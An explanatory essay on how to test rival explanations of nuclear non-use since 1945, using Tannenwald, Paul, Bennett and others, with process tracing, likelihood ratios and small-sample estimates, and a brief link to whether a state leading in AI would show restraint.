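# How to test explanations of why powerful states held back, from nuclear non-use to AI

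## The question and the rival explanations

No state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and then Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. Scholars call this record the non-use of nuclear weapons. The United States later fought wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, although its enemies had none to retaliate with. It settled for a truce in Korea after a long stalemate, and it lost the war in Vietnam.

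Non-use here has the narrow meaning that the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) gives it in *The Nuclear Taboo*. She counts as "use" only dropping or launching a weapon for any purpose other than a test, so threats and deployments are excluded. Carol Atkinson objects to this definition in her review of Tannenwald's later book for Strategic Studies Quarterly. She compares a nuclear power to a man in an alley who opens his coat to show a pistol and tells a stranger to leave, getting what he wants from the gun without firing it. The objection is fair, and it limits what the record can show, because states that have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945 have still benefited greatly from having one.

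### American superiority and how long it lasted

The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The test changed the balance slowly because Moscow had little means of hitting American territory. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, by Tannenwald's figures. The United States began to be vulnerable to Soviet nuclear retaliation only in the late 1950s. After that, the two countries were in a state of mutual vulnerability, meaning either could devastate the other even after being struck first.

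So for a decade or more one state could have used nuclear weapons at fairly low risk to its own cities. Many people at the time expected someone to use them. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the 2007 book that grew out of her article, Tannenwald quotes the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called it a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

### Deterrence, and what it leaves unexplained

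The usual answer is deterrence, meaning that leaders held back because they feared the enemy or its ally would retaliate or widen the war. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of this view, thought it took very little reasoning to see that launching an attack that might bring nuclear retaliation is folly. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), an article in the journal International Organization, separates two mechanisms within deterrence. One is cost, where the scale of the possible damage stops a leader even if retaliation is unlikely. The other is credibility, where the damage matters only to the extent that the leader believes the enemy would carry out the threat.

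Deterrence gives a good account of why Washington and Moscow did not strike each other after the late 1950s. Tannenwald's complaint is that it covers only part of the record, and she lists several anomalies:

- Nuclear powers also spared enemies that could not retaliate. The Americans did so in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991, the British in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it accepted defeat.
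- States without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them. China attacked American forces in Korea, North Vietnam fought the United States, Argentina fought Britain, and in 1991 Iraq attacked American forces and Israel, which between them had some 20,000 warheads.
- Small states without nuclear weapons have not lived in constant fear of nuclear attack, though they have no defence against one.
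- Many states that could have built a bomb did not, among them Sweden and Switzerland, which had no American guarantee to shelter under.

These cases do not all carry the same weight. Vietnam is less clear-cut than it looks, because North Vietnam had powerful friends and American officials worried about drawing China into the war. However, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered very little, if at all. Restraint against Argentina and Iraq is harder to explain by deterrence, since neither had an ally likely to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. But Britain and the United States were winning those wars with conventional forces and had no pressing reason to use nuclear weapons.

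The attacks on nuclear states don't show why the attackers expected non-use. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995), T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, examined what such attackers expected beforehand. An attacker may expect non-use because it thinks its enemy is under a moral prohibition or because it thinks the bombs would be no help on the battlefield, and the attack looks the same either way. Sweden and Switzerland chose not to acquire the weapon, which is a different decision from not using one.

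### Utility, opinion and taboo

The utility explanation is that states did not use nuclear weapons because the weapons would not have achieved enough militarily. There were too few good targets, or too few bombs to spare, or the troops had not been trained to fight alongside them. *Atomic Aversion*, by Press, Sagan and Valentino, comes closest to arguing for this explanation, though its evidence is a survey experiment on the American public rather than a record of decisions. The experiment found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and people's answers depended largely on whether the weapon would work.

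Vietnam is hard for this view to explain. Fairly small nuclear weapons could have hit ports, supply lines, bridges, railways and airfields, and Bundy thought afterwards that such strikes might have killed fewer people than the war did. Paul objects more generally in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that non-use has been constant even though military usefulness varies from war to war. The objection is reasonable, but it would be stronger if a nuclear strike had plainly been useful in many wars.

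The opinion explanation is that leaders held back because they feared the political reaction at home, among allies or in the wider world, whatever they thought of the weapon themselves. Paul is again the closest to a main proponent, since he makes the user's reputation the primary cause. Polls suggest that American voters were not much of a barrier. Tannenwald reports that 80 percent of Americans surveyed after the war supported the bombings of 1945. Paul's own *Taboo or tradition?* (2010) cites a 2002 Washington Post and ABC News poll in which six in ten accepted a nuclear response if Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi ruler, ordered chemical or biological attacks on American troops. Foreign opinion may have been a stronger barrier, and the explanation has to rely on it almost entirely in the Soviet case, where the government had little to fear from an electorate.

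Tannenwald argues that leaders held back because of a taboo, meaning that they or others thought using nuclear weapons was wrong or simply not done. She defines the taboo as a belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself, because otherwise non-use would be both the evidence for the taboo and the thing it explains. In her account, the belief has three kinds of effect. It forbids an act that leaders might otherwise choose. It sorts weapons into categories, so that a small nuclear bomb counts as a "weapon of mass destruction" and a large conventional one does not. It can also draw criticism away from what is still permitted, such as heavy conventional bombing. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) attributes the growth of the taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons, and says it grew despite steady resistance from the American government.

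Timing is the worst problem for the taboo explanation. The American advantage was greatest when the taboo was, by Tannenwald's own account, either absent or just emerging, so something else must explain much of the restraint in those years. Paul raises a second objection, that a real taboo, such as the one against incest or cannibalism, forbids even talk of breaking it, while nuclear states have written strategies that call for nuclear use in certain circumstances. Tannenwald concedes that the early norm was not strictly a taboo, but she keeps the word partly because the leaders themselves used it.

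The taboo and opinion explanations also overlap. Suppose a president has no moral objection to the bomb but refuses a strike because he expects it to revolt allied governments. Tannenwald would attribute the refusal to the taboo, because it shaped the consequences the president expected. The opinion explanation fits equally well. She admits that public opinion can belong to either explanation, depending on how much moral content it has. When evidence is said to "support the taboo," it therefore helps to check whether the leader shared the moral objection or only feared people who did.

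### Precedent, tradition, luck and the decline of war

A smaller explanation, among several besides these four, is the fear of setting a precedent. A state that uses the bomb shows others that it is usable, and may later have it used against itself. Tannenwald found only scant evidence of this fear in American records from the early 1950s, and thinks it stayed remote from policymakers' minds at least until the spread of nuclear weapons became an issue in the early 1960s.

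Paul calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition". In his account, the weapon was so horrific that using it would have damaged a state's reputation, which led states to hold back. Each decision to hold back made the next one easier, and the practice became an informal norm. This norm is weaker than a taboo, and Paul thinks it only partly explains why non-nuclear states were spared nuclear attack. He also thinks governments can change it if circumstances press them hard enough.

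A third suggestion is that major powers no longer wanted to fight large wars of any kind. The political scientist John Mueller even calls nuclear weapons irrelevant to the long peace between them. This may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but it doesn't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in the wars it did fight in Korea and Vietnam.

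Luck is another explanation, and Tannenwald allows for an element of it. In the Korean War, for example, China agreed to acceptable terms only weeks after Washington had approved a contingency plan that included atomic strikes. Luck has no mechanism to test, but it leaves less for the other explanations to account for.

### Why the cause matters when the outcome is known

Everyone agrees that the weapons stayed unused, but the cause matters because each explanation makes the restraint depend on something different, and the restraint should end when that thing goes. If deterrence caused it, an enemy with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally has no protection. If the weapons stayed unused because they had little military value, a more useful weapon would end the restraint. If public opinion restrained leaders, a single atrocity could change that opinion. A taboo might survive all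 of these changes but weaken if one state broke it and suffered little for doing so.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* uses new low-yield, high-accuracy nuclear weapons as an example. It cites an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older Minuteman III missile, and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. If leaders have held back because of the consequences of nuclear war or the harm to civilians, these weapons make use more likely. If they have held back because any nuclear weapon is taboo, the smaller death toll should make little difference. If credible threats are what deter use, the new weapons might even make it less likely, since an enemy would find it easier to believe that someone would fire them. The explanations therefore give conflicting forecasts for the same weapons, and eighty years of non-use is not enough to show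 which is right.

The question is somewhat urgent. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that the norms that had helped prevent nuclear catastrophe were "under strain" (*Hiroshima urges leaders to abolish nuclear weapons on 81st A-bomb anniversary*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The early American nuclear advantage is one of the few cases in which a state had a decisive weapon that its enemies lacked and did not fully exploit its advantage. People who worry about a future state with a commanding lead in AI study this history to learn whether such a state would show AI restraint, meaning that it would choose not to use its lead to dominate others. The nuclear record can help them only if they know what produced the restraint.

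### Why a non-event is hard to explain

A non-event is something that could have happened and did not. A general may have proposed a nuclear strike and been refused, or nobody may have proposed one. Tannenwald acknowledges that the causes of non-events are "notoriously difficult to pin down". One reason she gives is that non-use coincided with several other features of the Cold War, including the absence of conventional war between the major powers, the division of the world into two blocs, and the accepted spheres of influence in Europe. Any of these might have caused non-use, or might share a cause with it.

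Non-use is also hard to explain because a nuclear strike needs many conditions to hold at once, such as a weapon, a target, a willing president and a tolerable risk, and the absence of any one is enough to prevent it. When several are missing, each would have prevented the strike on its own, so there is no obvious way to tell which one did. A strike that nobody proposed may also leave no written record, whereas events tend to leave orders, dates and witnesses.

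Some writers conclude that explaining nuclear non-use is close to hopeless. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that historians have worked through millions of pages on the First World War, which did happen, and still disagree about its causes. Tannenwald (2007), in *Explaining non-use*, a chapter of her book, replies that scholars often study important non-occurrences, such as the revolutions that some countries never had. She is right that the work is possible, but the historians' disagreement is a reason to suspect any confident claim that a single cause explains eighty years of non-use. Particular decisions in which somebody argued for using the bomb and somebody else said no are more promising to study.

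### Process tracing and the likelihood ratio

The method for such decisions is process tracing. The researcher takes one case, asks what traces each explanation would have left in the decision-making, and looks for them. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a trace favors one explanation over a rival. It is the probability of finding that trace if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true.

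Take a dinner guest who leaves her wine untouched. Her host can think of two reasons, that she has to drive home or that she does not drink, and thinks them equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then he notices car keys beside her plate. If driving is the reason, he would expect to see keys nine times in ten. If she does not drink he might still see them, say, 45 times in a hundred, because plenty of non-drinkers drive. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.45, or 2. The rule for combining it with what he thought before is a multiplication:

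new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of driving. Then a friend mentions that the guest came by train last month and drank nothing then either. The chance of that is one in ten if driving is her only reason and nine in ten if she does not drink, so the odds are multiplied by 1/9 and fall to 2 to 9. The keys fitted the driving explanation very well but were weak evidence for it, because they fitted the other explanation too. Her own explanation may be even weaker evidence, since non-drinkers also say "I'm driving" to avoid a conversation.

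The figures are guesses, and the calculation works only if the second clue doesn't just repeat the first. It also assumes that only one of the two explanations can be true, but the guest may be a non-drinker who also drove. The host would then have to ask whether she would have taken the wine if she had come by train. Causes are often mixed in nuclear history too, and Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo was the only cause of non-use or even the largest. She claims that without it "there might have been more 'use.'" The rival explanation is that fear of retaliation, the lack of targets and other material reasons would have been enough without any taboo.

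## Choosing the cases, and what their number can show

Process tracing examines one decision at a time, so a researcher must first choose which decisions to study. Nearly 30,000 days have passed since August 1945 without a nuclear strike, far too many to examine, and on most of them nobody had any reason to order one. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Iceland during their fishing disputes, for example, but that is not evidence for any particular explanation of non-use.

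A negative case is one in which the outcome did not occur. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to keep only the negative cases in which it could have occurred. Breaking this rule can make a weak theory look strong. Ragin (2023), in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, explains that irrelevant cases usually lack both the supposed cause and the outcome, which counts as support in a correlation. Suppose somebody claims that desperate wars lead to nuclear use. The bombing of Japan fits the claim, but so does every day with no desperate war and no nuclear use. Adding those days to the data makes the correlation look stronger, though none of them tests the claim.

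Researchers can still disagree about what was possible. Ragin's example is mass protest against the austerity that the International Monetary Fund demands of debtor countries. A study of these protests could cover every poor country, only those in debt, or only those that accepted harsh terms from the Fund. A study of non-use could likewise cover all nuclear states, those at war, or those losing a war to an enemy that cannot retaliate. Each narrower choice leaves fewer but more relevant cases.

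### Bennett's criteria and his list

Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, a chapter of a 2021 book on nuclear risk, sets out criteria for nuclear weapons in particular. He says that leaders seriously considered a deliberate nuclear strike if any one of five things happened:

- A top political or military leader argued for possible nuclear use at a high-level meeting about using force.
- A top leader ordered a study of nuclear use, or contingency plans for it, during a crisis. Routine planning outside a crisis does not count.
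- A top leader asked another state for help or approval, or sent somebody to ask.
- A top leader authorized a particular use, even conditionally, and even if he later took the order back.
- A top leader put nuclear forces on higher alert in a crisis, even if only to guard against a first strike by the enemy.

He finds twelve well-documented contexts that qualify, all between 1948 and 1973.

| Year | Context | What put it on the list |
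|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Berlin crisis | James Forrestal, the American defense secretary, recommended a preventive strike on the Soviet Union |
| 1951 | Korean War | General Douglas MacArthur asked repeatedly for authority to use nuclear weapons |
| 1953 | Korean War | President Eisenhower considered nuclear use as a way to end the war |
| 1954 | Dien Bien Phu, Vietnam | French and American officials discussed American nuclear strikes to save a French garrison under siege |
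| 1954–55 and 1958 | Taiwan Strait | Eisenhower and his secretary of state threatened nuclear use in public and sent nuclear-capable forces |
| 1961 | Berlin crisis | President Kennedy heard a briefing on a nuclear first strike and asked detailed questions about it |
| 1961–64 | China's nuclear programme | American officials studied an attack on it, possibly with a small nuclear weapon |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered nuclear options |
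| 1968 | Khe Sanh, Vietnam | General William Westmoreland set up a secret study of nuclear options |
| 1969 | North Korea | The Nixon administration drew up options, one of them nuclear, after North Korea shot down an American spy plane |
| 1969 | Soviet–Chinese border | A KGB official sounded out the Americans about a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites |
| 1973 | Middle East war | Washington raised its nuclear alert, and Israel's prime minister refused to let her defence minister prepare a demonstration blast |

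The entries vary widely. One is a president asking how a first strike would work, and another is a KGB official asking how Washington would react to an attack that might not have been nuclear. Bennett would rather include a case that later proves irrelevant than miss a relevant one, which is sensible for a first list. But he also counts the Korean War as two entries and the two Taiwan Strait crises as one, so the total of twelve depends partly on how he divides events into cases.

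His negative cases are situations in which leaders did none of the five things, although other leaders in similar circumstances had done at least one. Typically, the state is fighting a costly or losing conventional war against an enemy with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. His candidates include Britain in the Falklands in 1982, Israel in 1967 (if it had a usable weapon by then), India in its crises with Pakistan in 1987 and 1990, and Israel under Iraqi missile attack in 1991. He also lists nine occasions on which a state attacked or considered attacking another's nuclear programme, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and says it is unlikely that anyone seriously considered using nuclear weapons in them. The American wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003 are borderline. In both, the president publicly refused to rule out a nuclear reply to chemical weapons,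 but Bennett finds no evidence that either president seriously considered one.

### Leaders who never raised the question

All five of Bennett's criteria require someone to act. A prime minister who finds a nuclear strike unthinkable will not argue for one, order a study, sound out an ally or raise the alert, so she meets none of the criteria. But a very strong taboo would have this same effect. Tannenwald expects the most deeply rooted taboo to become an assumption that decision makers share and never voice. A researcher who studied only the twelve contexts would therefore be studying the leaders whom any taboo constrained least, and would probably underestimate the taboo's strength.

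The negative cases are meant to correct this, but they are hard to interpret. There is no credible public evidence that the British government considered a nuclear strike on Argentina, although some of the ships it sent south carried nuclear weapons. Ministers may have found such a strike unthinkable, they may have seen no need for one in a war they were winning, or the relevant papers may still be secret.

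The possibility principle makes the problem worse if it is applied too strictly. If ministers could not conceive of a nuclear strike, a strike was in one sense impossible, and the study would drop the Falklands because the taboo had worked so well. It would likewise drop cases that support the utility explanation if a lack of good targets made a strike count as "impossible". To avoid this, researchers can judge possibility, as far as possible, by conditions that are not the cause of restraint in any of the rival explanations. A state that had a bomb it could deliver and was fighting a war in which it had something serious to lose should stay on the list, whatever its leaders thought.

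Valentine (2016), in *Decisiveness*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, tries another remedy. He argues that nobody can scientifically test explanations of an outcome that never varies, so he studies something that did vary, which is how strongly leaders argued for using the bomb. He grades them on a four-step scale:

- opposition without calculation
- uncertainty
- support under certain conditions
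- active support

The lowest grade is for leaders who reject the bomb without weighing its benefits, so the data can include cases of the taboo, which Bennett's criteria leave out. However, a leader can receive this grade only by voicing the rejection to someone. Valentine also grants that advocacy does not lead automatically or directly to action. MacArthur's enthusiasm for the bomb, for example, mattered only to the extent that it influenced President Truman.

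Valentine's premise is too strong, because two decisions can end the same way and still leave different evidence. Cases of non-use also vary more than they appear to. Ragin suggests asking what happened instead in every negative case. The outcomes range from defeat in Vietnam to conventional victory in the Falklands and the Gulf. A government that accepts defeat without using the bomb gives up much more than one that wins without it, so Vietnam is a more demanding test of restraint than the Falklands.

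### Tannenwald's four cases

Tannenwald studies four American cases: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam in the 1960s and the Gulf War of 1991. The United States used nuclear weapons only in the first. The cases run from before the Cold War to its end, which lets her look for change over time. She chose the United States because it has considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other state, has relied on nuclear weapons most heavily in its defence policy, has resisted any legal ban on using them first, and has used them.

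Her other reason for choosing these wars is that no enemy in them could reply with nuclear weapons. If the fear of mutual destruction is enough to explain non-use, she says, there is no need to consider a taboo, so she looks at cases where that fear was absent. This reasoning is sound, because a taboo's effect is easier to detect when that fear can't also explain the restraint.

Tannenwald's cases, in which the opponent had no nuclear weapons, can show that something besides direct retaliation restrained American presidents. They cannot show how much the threat of retaliation restrained Kennedy in 1962, and evidence that a taboo worked in Vietnam would not make deterrence a smaller part of the explanation for Cuba. They also don't rule out deterrence altogether, because the nuclear-armed Soviet Union backed North Korea, China and North Vietnam. Valentine screens for this more carefully by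 asking how much the nuclear-armed backer had at stake, whether it could deliver a nuclear reply, and whether it had publicly promised one. By those standards he finds the threat of nuclear retaliation weak in Korea and Vietnam, and also in Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union fought from 1979 to 1989. But even a weak threat can matter, because a president may worry about a small chance of a very large war.

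Japan gives Tannenwald a case of use to compare with three of non-use, but the comparison is limited evidence for the effect of a taboo because 1945 differed from the later wars in many other ways. The bomb was new, no other state had one, years of fire-bombing had already destroyed whole cities, and most of the officials who knew about the weapon assumed that the United States would use it once it was ready. Comparing the later cases with each other is more informative. American leaders considered using the bomb in Korea but, by Tannenwald's account, gave it little serious thought in Vietnam or the Gulf. A strengthening taboo would produce that pattern, but so would better conventional weapons.

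### Mostly American decisions

Eleven of Bennett's twelve contexts involve American decisions, and the exception is the Soviet–Chinese border clash. One reason is that the United States has released more of its records than any other nuclear state. But studies that set out to look elsewhere run into the same difficulty. Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate* asks why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. Wars between the two happen about as often as wars in which neither side has nuclear weapons. According to Mehta in *Book Review Roundtable*, Avey's four main cases are the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, Korea, the Egyptian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Gulf War. In the same roundtable, Ariel Petrovics, then a fellow at Harvard, objects that the nuclear power is the United States in three of these cases and one of its closest partners in the fourth. She suggests that the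 United States may be unusually restrained because of its checks and balances or its part in creating the taboo.

Tannenwald could reasonably answer that the United States is the hardest place to find restraint, since it had the most opportunities to use nuclear weapons and made the most plans to do so. But American governments fought these wars thousands of miles from home, and in none of them could a conventional army have overrun American territory. Israel, Pakistan and India are much closer to their enemies. The nearest thing to a test on Bennett's list is Israel in October 1973, when it had an estimated ten to twenty weapons. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted to prepare a demonstration blast in case Israel needed one, but Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused. One refusal is little evidence beside eleven American entries, so Bennett puts Israel, Pakistan, Russia and China among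 the countries where scholars should look for a taboo next.

### What a record of zero can show

If the cases are few and uneven, their number may still say something about the danger. Suppose that the chance of nuclear use is the same on every occasion, and call it p. Suppose also that the occasions are independent, so that what happens on one has no effect on the next. Then the chance of getting through n occasions without any use is

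chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. A common convention is to ask how high p could be before a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Bennett's twelve contexts, 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.78, so the bound is 22 percent per occasion. For Tannenwald's three cases of non-use, it is 63 percent. Even if presidents had been more likely than not to use the bomb in each of those three wars, non-use in all three would not have been very surprising.

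The bound is only a ceiling. We can get an estimate from a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. We start by treating every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjust for the record. After n occasions without use, the estimated chance of use on the next occasion is 1/(n + 2).

| What is counted | n | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
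| Tannenwald's cases of non-use | 3 | 63% | 20% |
| Bennett's contexts | 12 | 22% | 7% |
| The same, with five candidate wars and crises and two borderline wars | 19 | 15% | 5% |
| The same, with nine attacks or planned attacks on nuclear programmes | 28 | 10% | 3% |
| Years since August 1945 | 81 | 3.6% a year | 1.2% a year |

For most of these counts, the bound is about three times Laplace's figure, because the bound is the highest rate the record does not rule out, while Laplace's figure is an average over all possible rates. The 22 percent and 3.6 percent bounds differ mostly because the first is per occasion and the second is per year. Twelve occasions in 81 years is about one every seven years, and a 22 percent chance every seven years comes to a little over 3 percent a year.

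The fourth row shows the effect of irrelevant cases. Adding nine episodes in which probably nobody thought of using a nuclear weapon lowers the bound from 15 percent to 10, so the world looks safer although we have learned nothing new. Counting years has the same fault on a larger scale. Bennett's list stops in 1973, so the yearly count includes more than fifty years in which, as far as his evidence goes, no leader seriously considered a deliberate strike. The count also begins just after the only two uses of nuclear weapons, which favors a low estimate. Counting the year that ended with Nagasaki as a year of use doubles the estimate from Laplace's rule, to 2.4 percent a year.

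Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the book that contains Bennett's chapter, points out that any constant yearly risk, however small, makes eventual use close to certain if it lasts long enough. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of no use next year is 82/83, the year after that 83/84, and so on. Multiplying these fractions over another 81 years gives 82/163, or almost exactly even odds. The record is also compatible with the upper bound of 3.6 percent a year, which gives only a 5 percent chance of another 81 years without use, and with a rate close to zero, which gives a chance of nearly 100 percent.

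### Cases that influence one another

These calculations assume the cases are independent, which is clearly false here. Five presidents account for the eleven American contexts, and several of them faced the question more than once with many of the same advisers. If each president and the Soviet case count once, n falls from twelve to six and the upper bound rises from 22 percent to 39 percent. If the first refusal had determined all the later ones, n would be one and the bound would be 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. Counting each year as a separate case has the same problem, because most years begin with the same leaders, weapons and disputes as the year before.

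Some of the explanations hold only if the cases are connected. If Paul is right that every decision to hold back made the next one easier, then p kept falling, and a single figure for it doesn't describe any particular moment. A nuclear strike would reverse that trend. Scouras says that frequencies are the wrong way to express the likelihood of nuclear attack, because the first use and the reaction to it would change the chance of a second.

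The wars are not a random sample either. Avey argues that states without nuclear weapons start wars with nuclear powers when they expect to stay below the point at which the enemy would use those weapons. They keep their aims limited, and those with strong armies tend to avoid such wars, because an army that can threaten a nuclear state's survival may provoke a nuclear reply. If he is right, the most dangerous wars are missing from the record because potential attackers saw the danger and did not start them. Nuclear use could be far more likely in a war of that kind than in any that took place.

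### Luck, and records that only survivors read

Luck may explain much of the record of non-use. If Bennett's twelve occasions were independent and each carried a 10 percent chance of use, the chance of no use on any of them would still have been 28 percent. If each carried a 50 percent chance, it would have been 1 in 4,096. Luck combined with moderate restraint is therefore a fairly good explanation of the record, though luck without restraint is a poor one.

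The near misses are the best evidence of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its commander, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him into surfacing and waiting for orders from Moscow. Of the three top officers aboard, Arkhipov was reportedly the only one who argued against the launch at first. Bennett says there is no way to know whether that makes the odds one in three or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even, without having heard about the submarine, a story that came out only in 2002. Cuba counts as one of twelve occasions in the arithmetic, the same as the KGB man's question, though it was surely many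 times more dangerous.

A further worry is that only survivors can read the record. If a nuclear war had killed everybody, no historians would be left to record it, so any historians who do exist will look back on a past without such a war, however dangerous that past was. On this argument, they cannot use a clean record to judge the risk of a war that leaves no survivors. One reply is that a dangerous world would have been less likely to produce historians, so their existence is some evidence of safety. Philosophers still dispute whether one's own existence can count as evidence in this way.

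Survivorship bias, which arises because we can study only the occasions that left someone alive to study them, has little effect on most of the cases in this literature. An atomic bomb on a Chinese airfield in 1951 or a North Vietnamese railway in 1968 would have left plenty of people to write about it. Suppose the true chance of use on each occasion is 20 percent, and one use in ten grows into a war that nobody survives. Survivors looking back would find a use on about 18 percent of occasions, which is close to the true rate. If every use led to such a war, they would find none. The bias is therefore a serious problem for estimating the risk of an all-out war between Washington and Moscow, but a slight one for explaining why nobody used a single bomb in Korea.

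### Why a count cannot choose between explanations

Deterrence, low utility, public opinion and taboo would each lead a government to hold back, so all four explanations predict an unbroken record of restraint. If they make that record about equally probable, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1, and the record barely changes the odds between them.

Sorting the cases by whether the enemy had nuclear weapons does not help much in showing whether deterrence prevented their use. In about eight of Bennett's twelve contexts the enemy had none, and in the other four at least one nuclear power faced another. Nobody used nuclear weapons in either group. Deterrence could have cut the chance of use from 20 percent to almost nothing in each of the four, because even with a 20 percent chance in each of the other eight, all eight would pass without nuclear use about one time in six.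 Deterrence could also have made no difference, with the chance close to zero in all twelve for some other reason. More cases without nuclear use would lower the upper limit on the estimated chance of use in both groups, but they could not show what had kept the chance low in either.

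## What each explanation predicts, and which documents would tell them apart

To tell the four explanations apart, a researcher has to compare what they predict about the discussion before each decision. A president who fears retaliation should ask about Soviet bombers, and one who doubts that the weapon would work should ask about targets. It is best to write these predictions down before opening the files, because the record of any long war contains remarks about retaliation, targets and morality, and a researcher who reads it first can find support for the explanation he already prefers.

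A prediction tests an explanation better when the researcher could not have known the answer. Bennett and Checkel (2012) suggest in *Process Tracing* that researchers predict what secret papers will show before governments release them. Checkel had tried this in a study of how officials influence one another inside international organisations. He based his predictions on interviews and documents, and minutes released later confirmed them.

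### Tannenwald's contest between two accounts

Tannenwald contrasts the predictions of a materialist account with those of a taboo account. In the materialist account, factors such as retaliation, stockpiles and targets explain non-use without moral beliefs. It combines the deterrence and utility explanations with some kinds of pressure from public opinion. It predicts that leaders talked about escalation, the weapon's military value, the number of bombs available and the cost of the alternatives. It also predicts that they judged a nuclear strike by its consequences for American interests, without asking whether it was right or wrong.

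The taboo account predicts what Tannenwald calls taboo talk, meaning explicit reference to a prohibition. A leader may expect other people to penalize a violation. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said at a private meeting in March 1953 that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". He resented this constraint and wanted the government to change it. Or a leader may simply think the act is wrong. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff during the Gulf War, reportedly answered a question about nuclear use with "we just don't do things like that". Tannenwald sees remarks like Sununu's as a sign of a deeper taboo, because the speaker is no longer weighing the consequences.

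She also looks at which side had to justify its position. In 1945 the burden of proof fell on the few officials who doubted that using the bomb was wise. By the mid-1960s it fell on anyone who wanted to discuss using it. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, recalled that a Pentagon official caught thinking seriously about nuclear use in Vietnam "would find his neck in the wringer". This measure is useful because researchers can apply it without knowing what officials privately thought. But the burden would also shift if officials had learned from experience that the weapon seldom helped, since proposals with a poor record need more defending.

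Tannenwald concludes that the taboo account is stronger because it captures more of the evidence. She argues that the materialist account can't explain the taboo talk, while the taboo account leaves plenty of room for material reasons. Both statements are true, but they do little to settle which account is better. An account that allows both material reasons and norms can never cover less than one that allows only material reasons, and adding any other influence on a president's decision would widen its coverage further.

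The likelihood ratio does not favour an account just because it allows for more kinds of remark. Suppose that four kinds of remark are equally likely under one account, while a rival assigns a 90 percent probability to the kind that then turns up. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.25, or 3.6 to 1 in favour of the rival, although both accounts allow for the remark.

Remarks about a taboo refute the claim that norms never entered the discussion. But the speakers may not have meant them, and counting the remarks that fit each explanation doesn't show what leaders would have done without the taboo.

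### Opinion that fits two explanations

Dulles's remark about world opinion counts as taboo talk under Tannenwald's rules, but the opinion explanation predicts it equally well. The evidence about President Nixon also fits both explanations. In 1969 his staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war that October. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, apparently opposed nuclear use mainly because it might make Nixon lose the 1972 election. Tannenwald thinks Nixon saw nothing wrong with using the bomb, and that the taboo restrained him because other people held it.

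That reading is reasonable, but Duck Hook doesn't support the taboo explanation over the opinion explanation. Nixon had kept the plan secret even from his secretaries of state and defence, so the marchers were protesting against the war in general. He might have cancelled a purely conventional attack for the same reason, which means the case may not even be evidence about nuclear weapons.

Even when people object to the bomb itself, their grounds may not be moral. Tannenwald describes public opposition to nuclear weapons as a mixture of fear, horror and moral disapproval, and says that Europeans were more opposed than Americans because they expected to live on the battlefield. People who object because they fear being bombed aren't enforcing a taboo. A researcher should therefore decide in advance to record who objected and why, and not to assign the evidence to any explanation where the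 documents don't show this.

In November 1950, a State Department official nearly separated these grounds. He warned that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing and still have a vastly different effect on world opinion. If the damage is the same, the difference in opinion must come from how people regard the weapon, or from their fear that an atomic war would spread.

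### Low utility with a moral cause

In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told MacArthur that Korea offered many large targets for nuclear attack but that American forces were badly prepared to strike them. Almost no troops had trained to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. A trial operation that autumn confirmed how hard it was to find massed enemy soldiers before they moved. This evidence appears to support the utility explanation.

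Tannenwald asks why the nuclear forces were so unready. Truman disliked treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon and had little enthusiasm for developing those forces in the years after 1945, so planning lagged. On her account, a moral inhibition may have delayed preparations, and the lack of preparation then made the bomb look useless. She argues similarly that American commanders in the Gulf War did not need nuclear weapons because they had good conventional ones, which existed partly because of the stigma on nuclear weapons.

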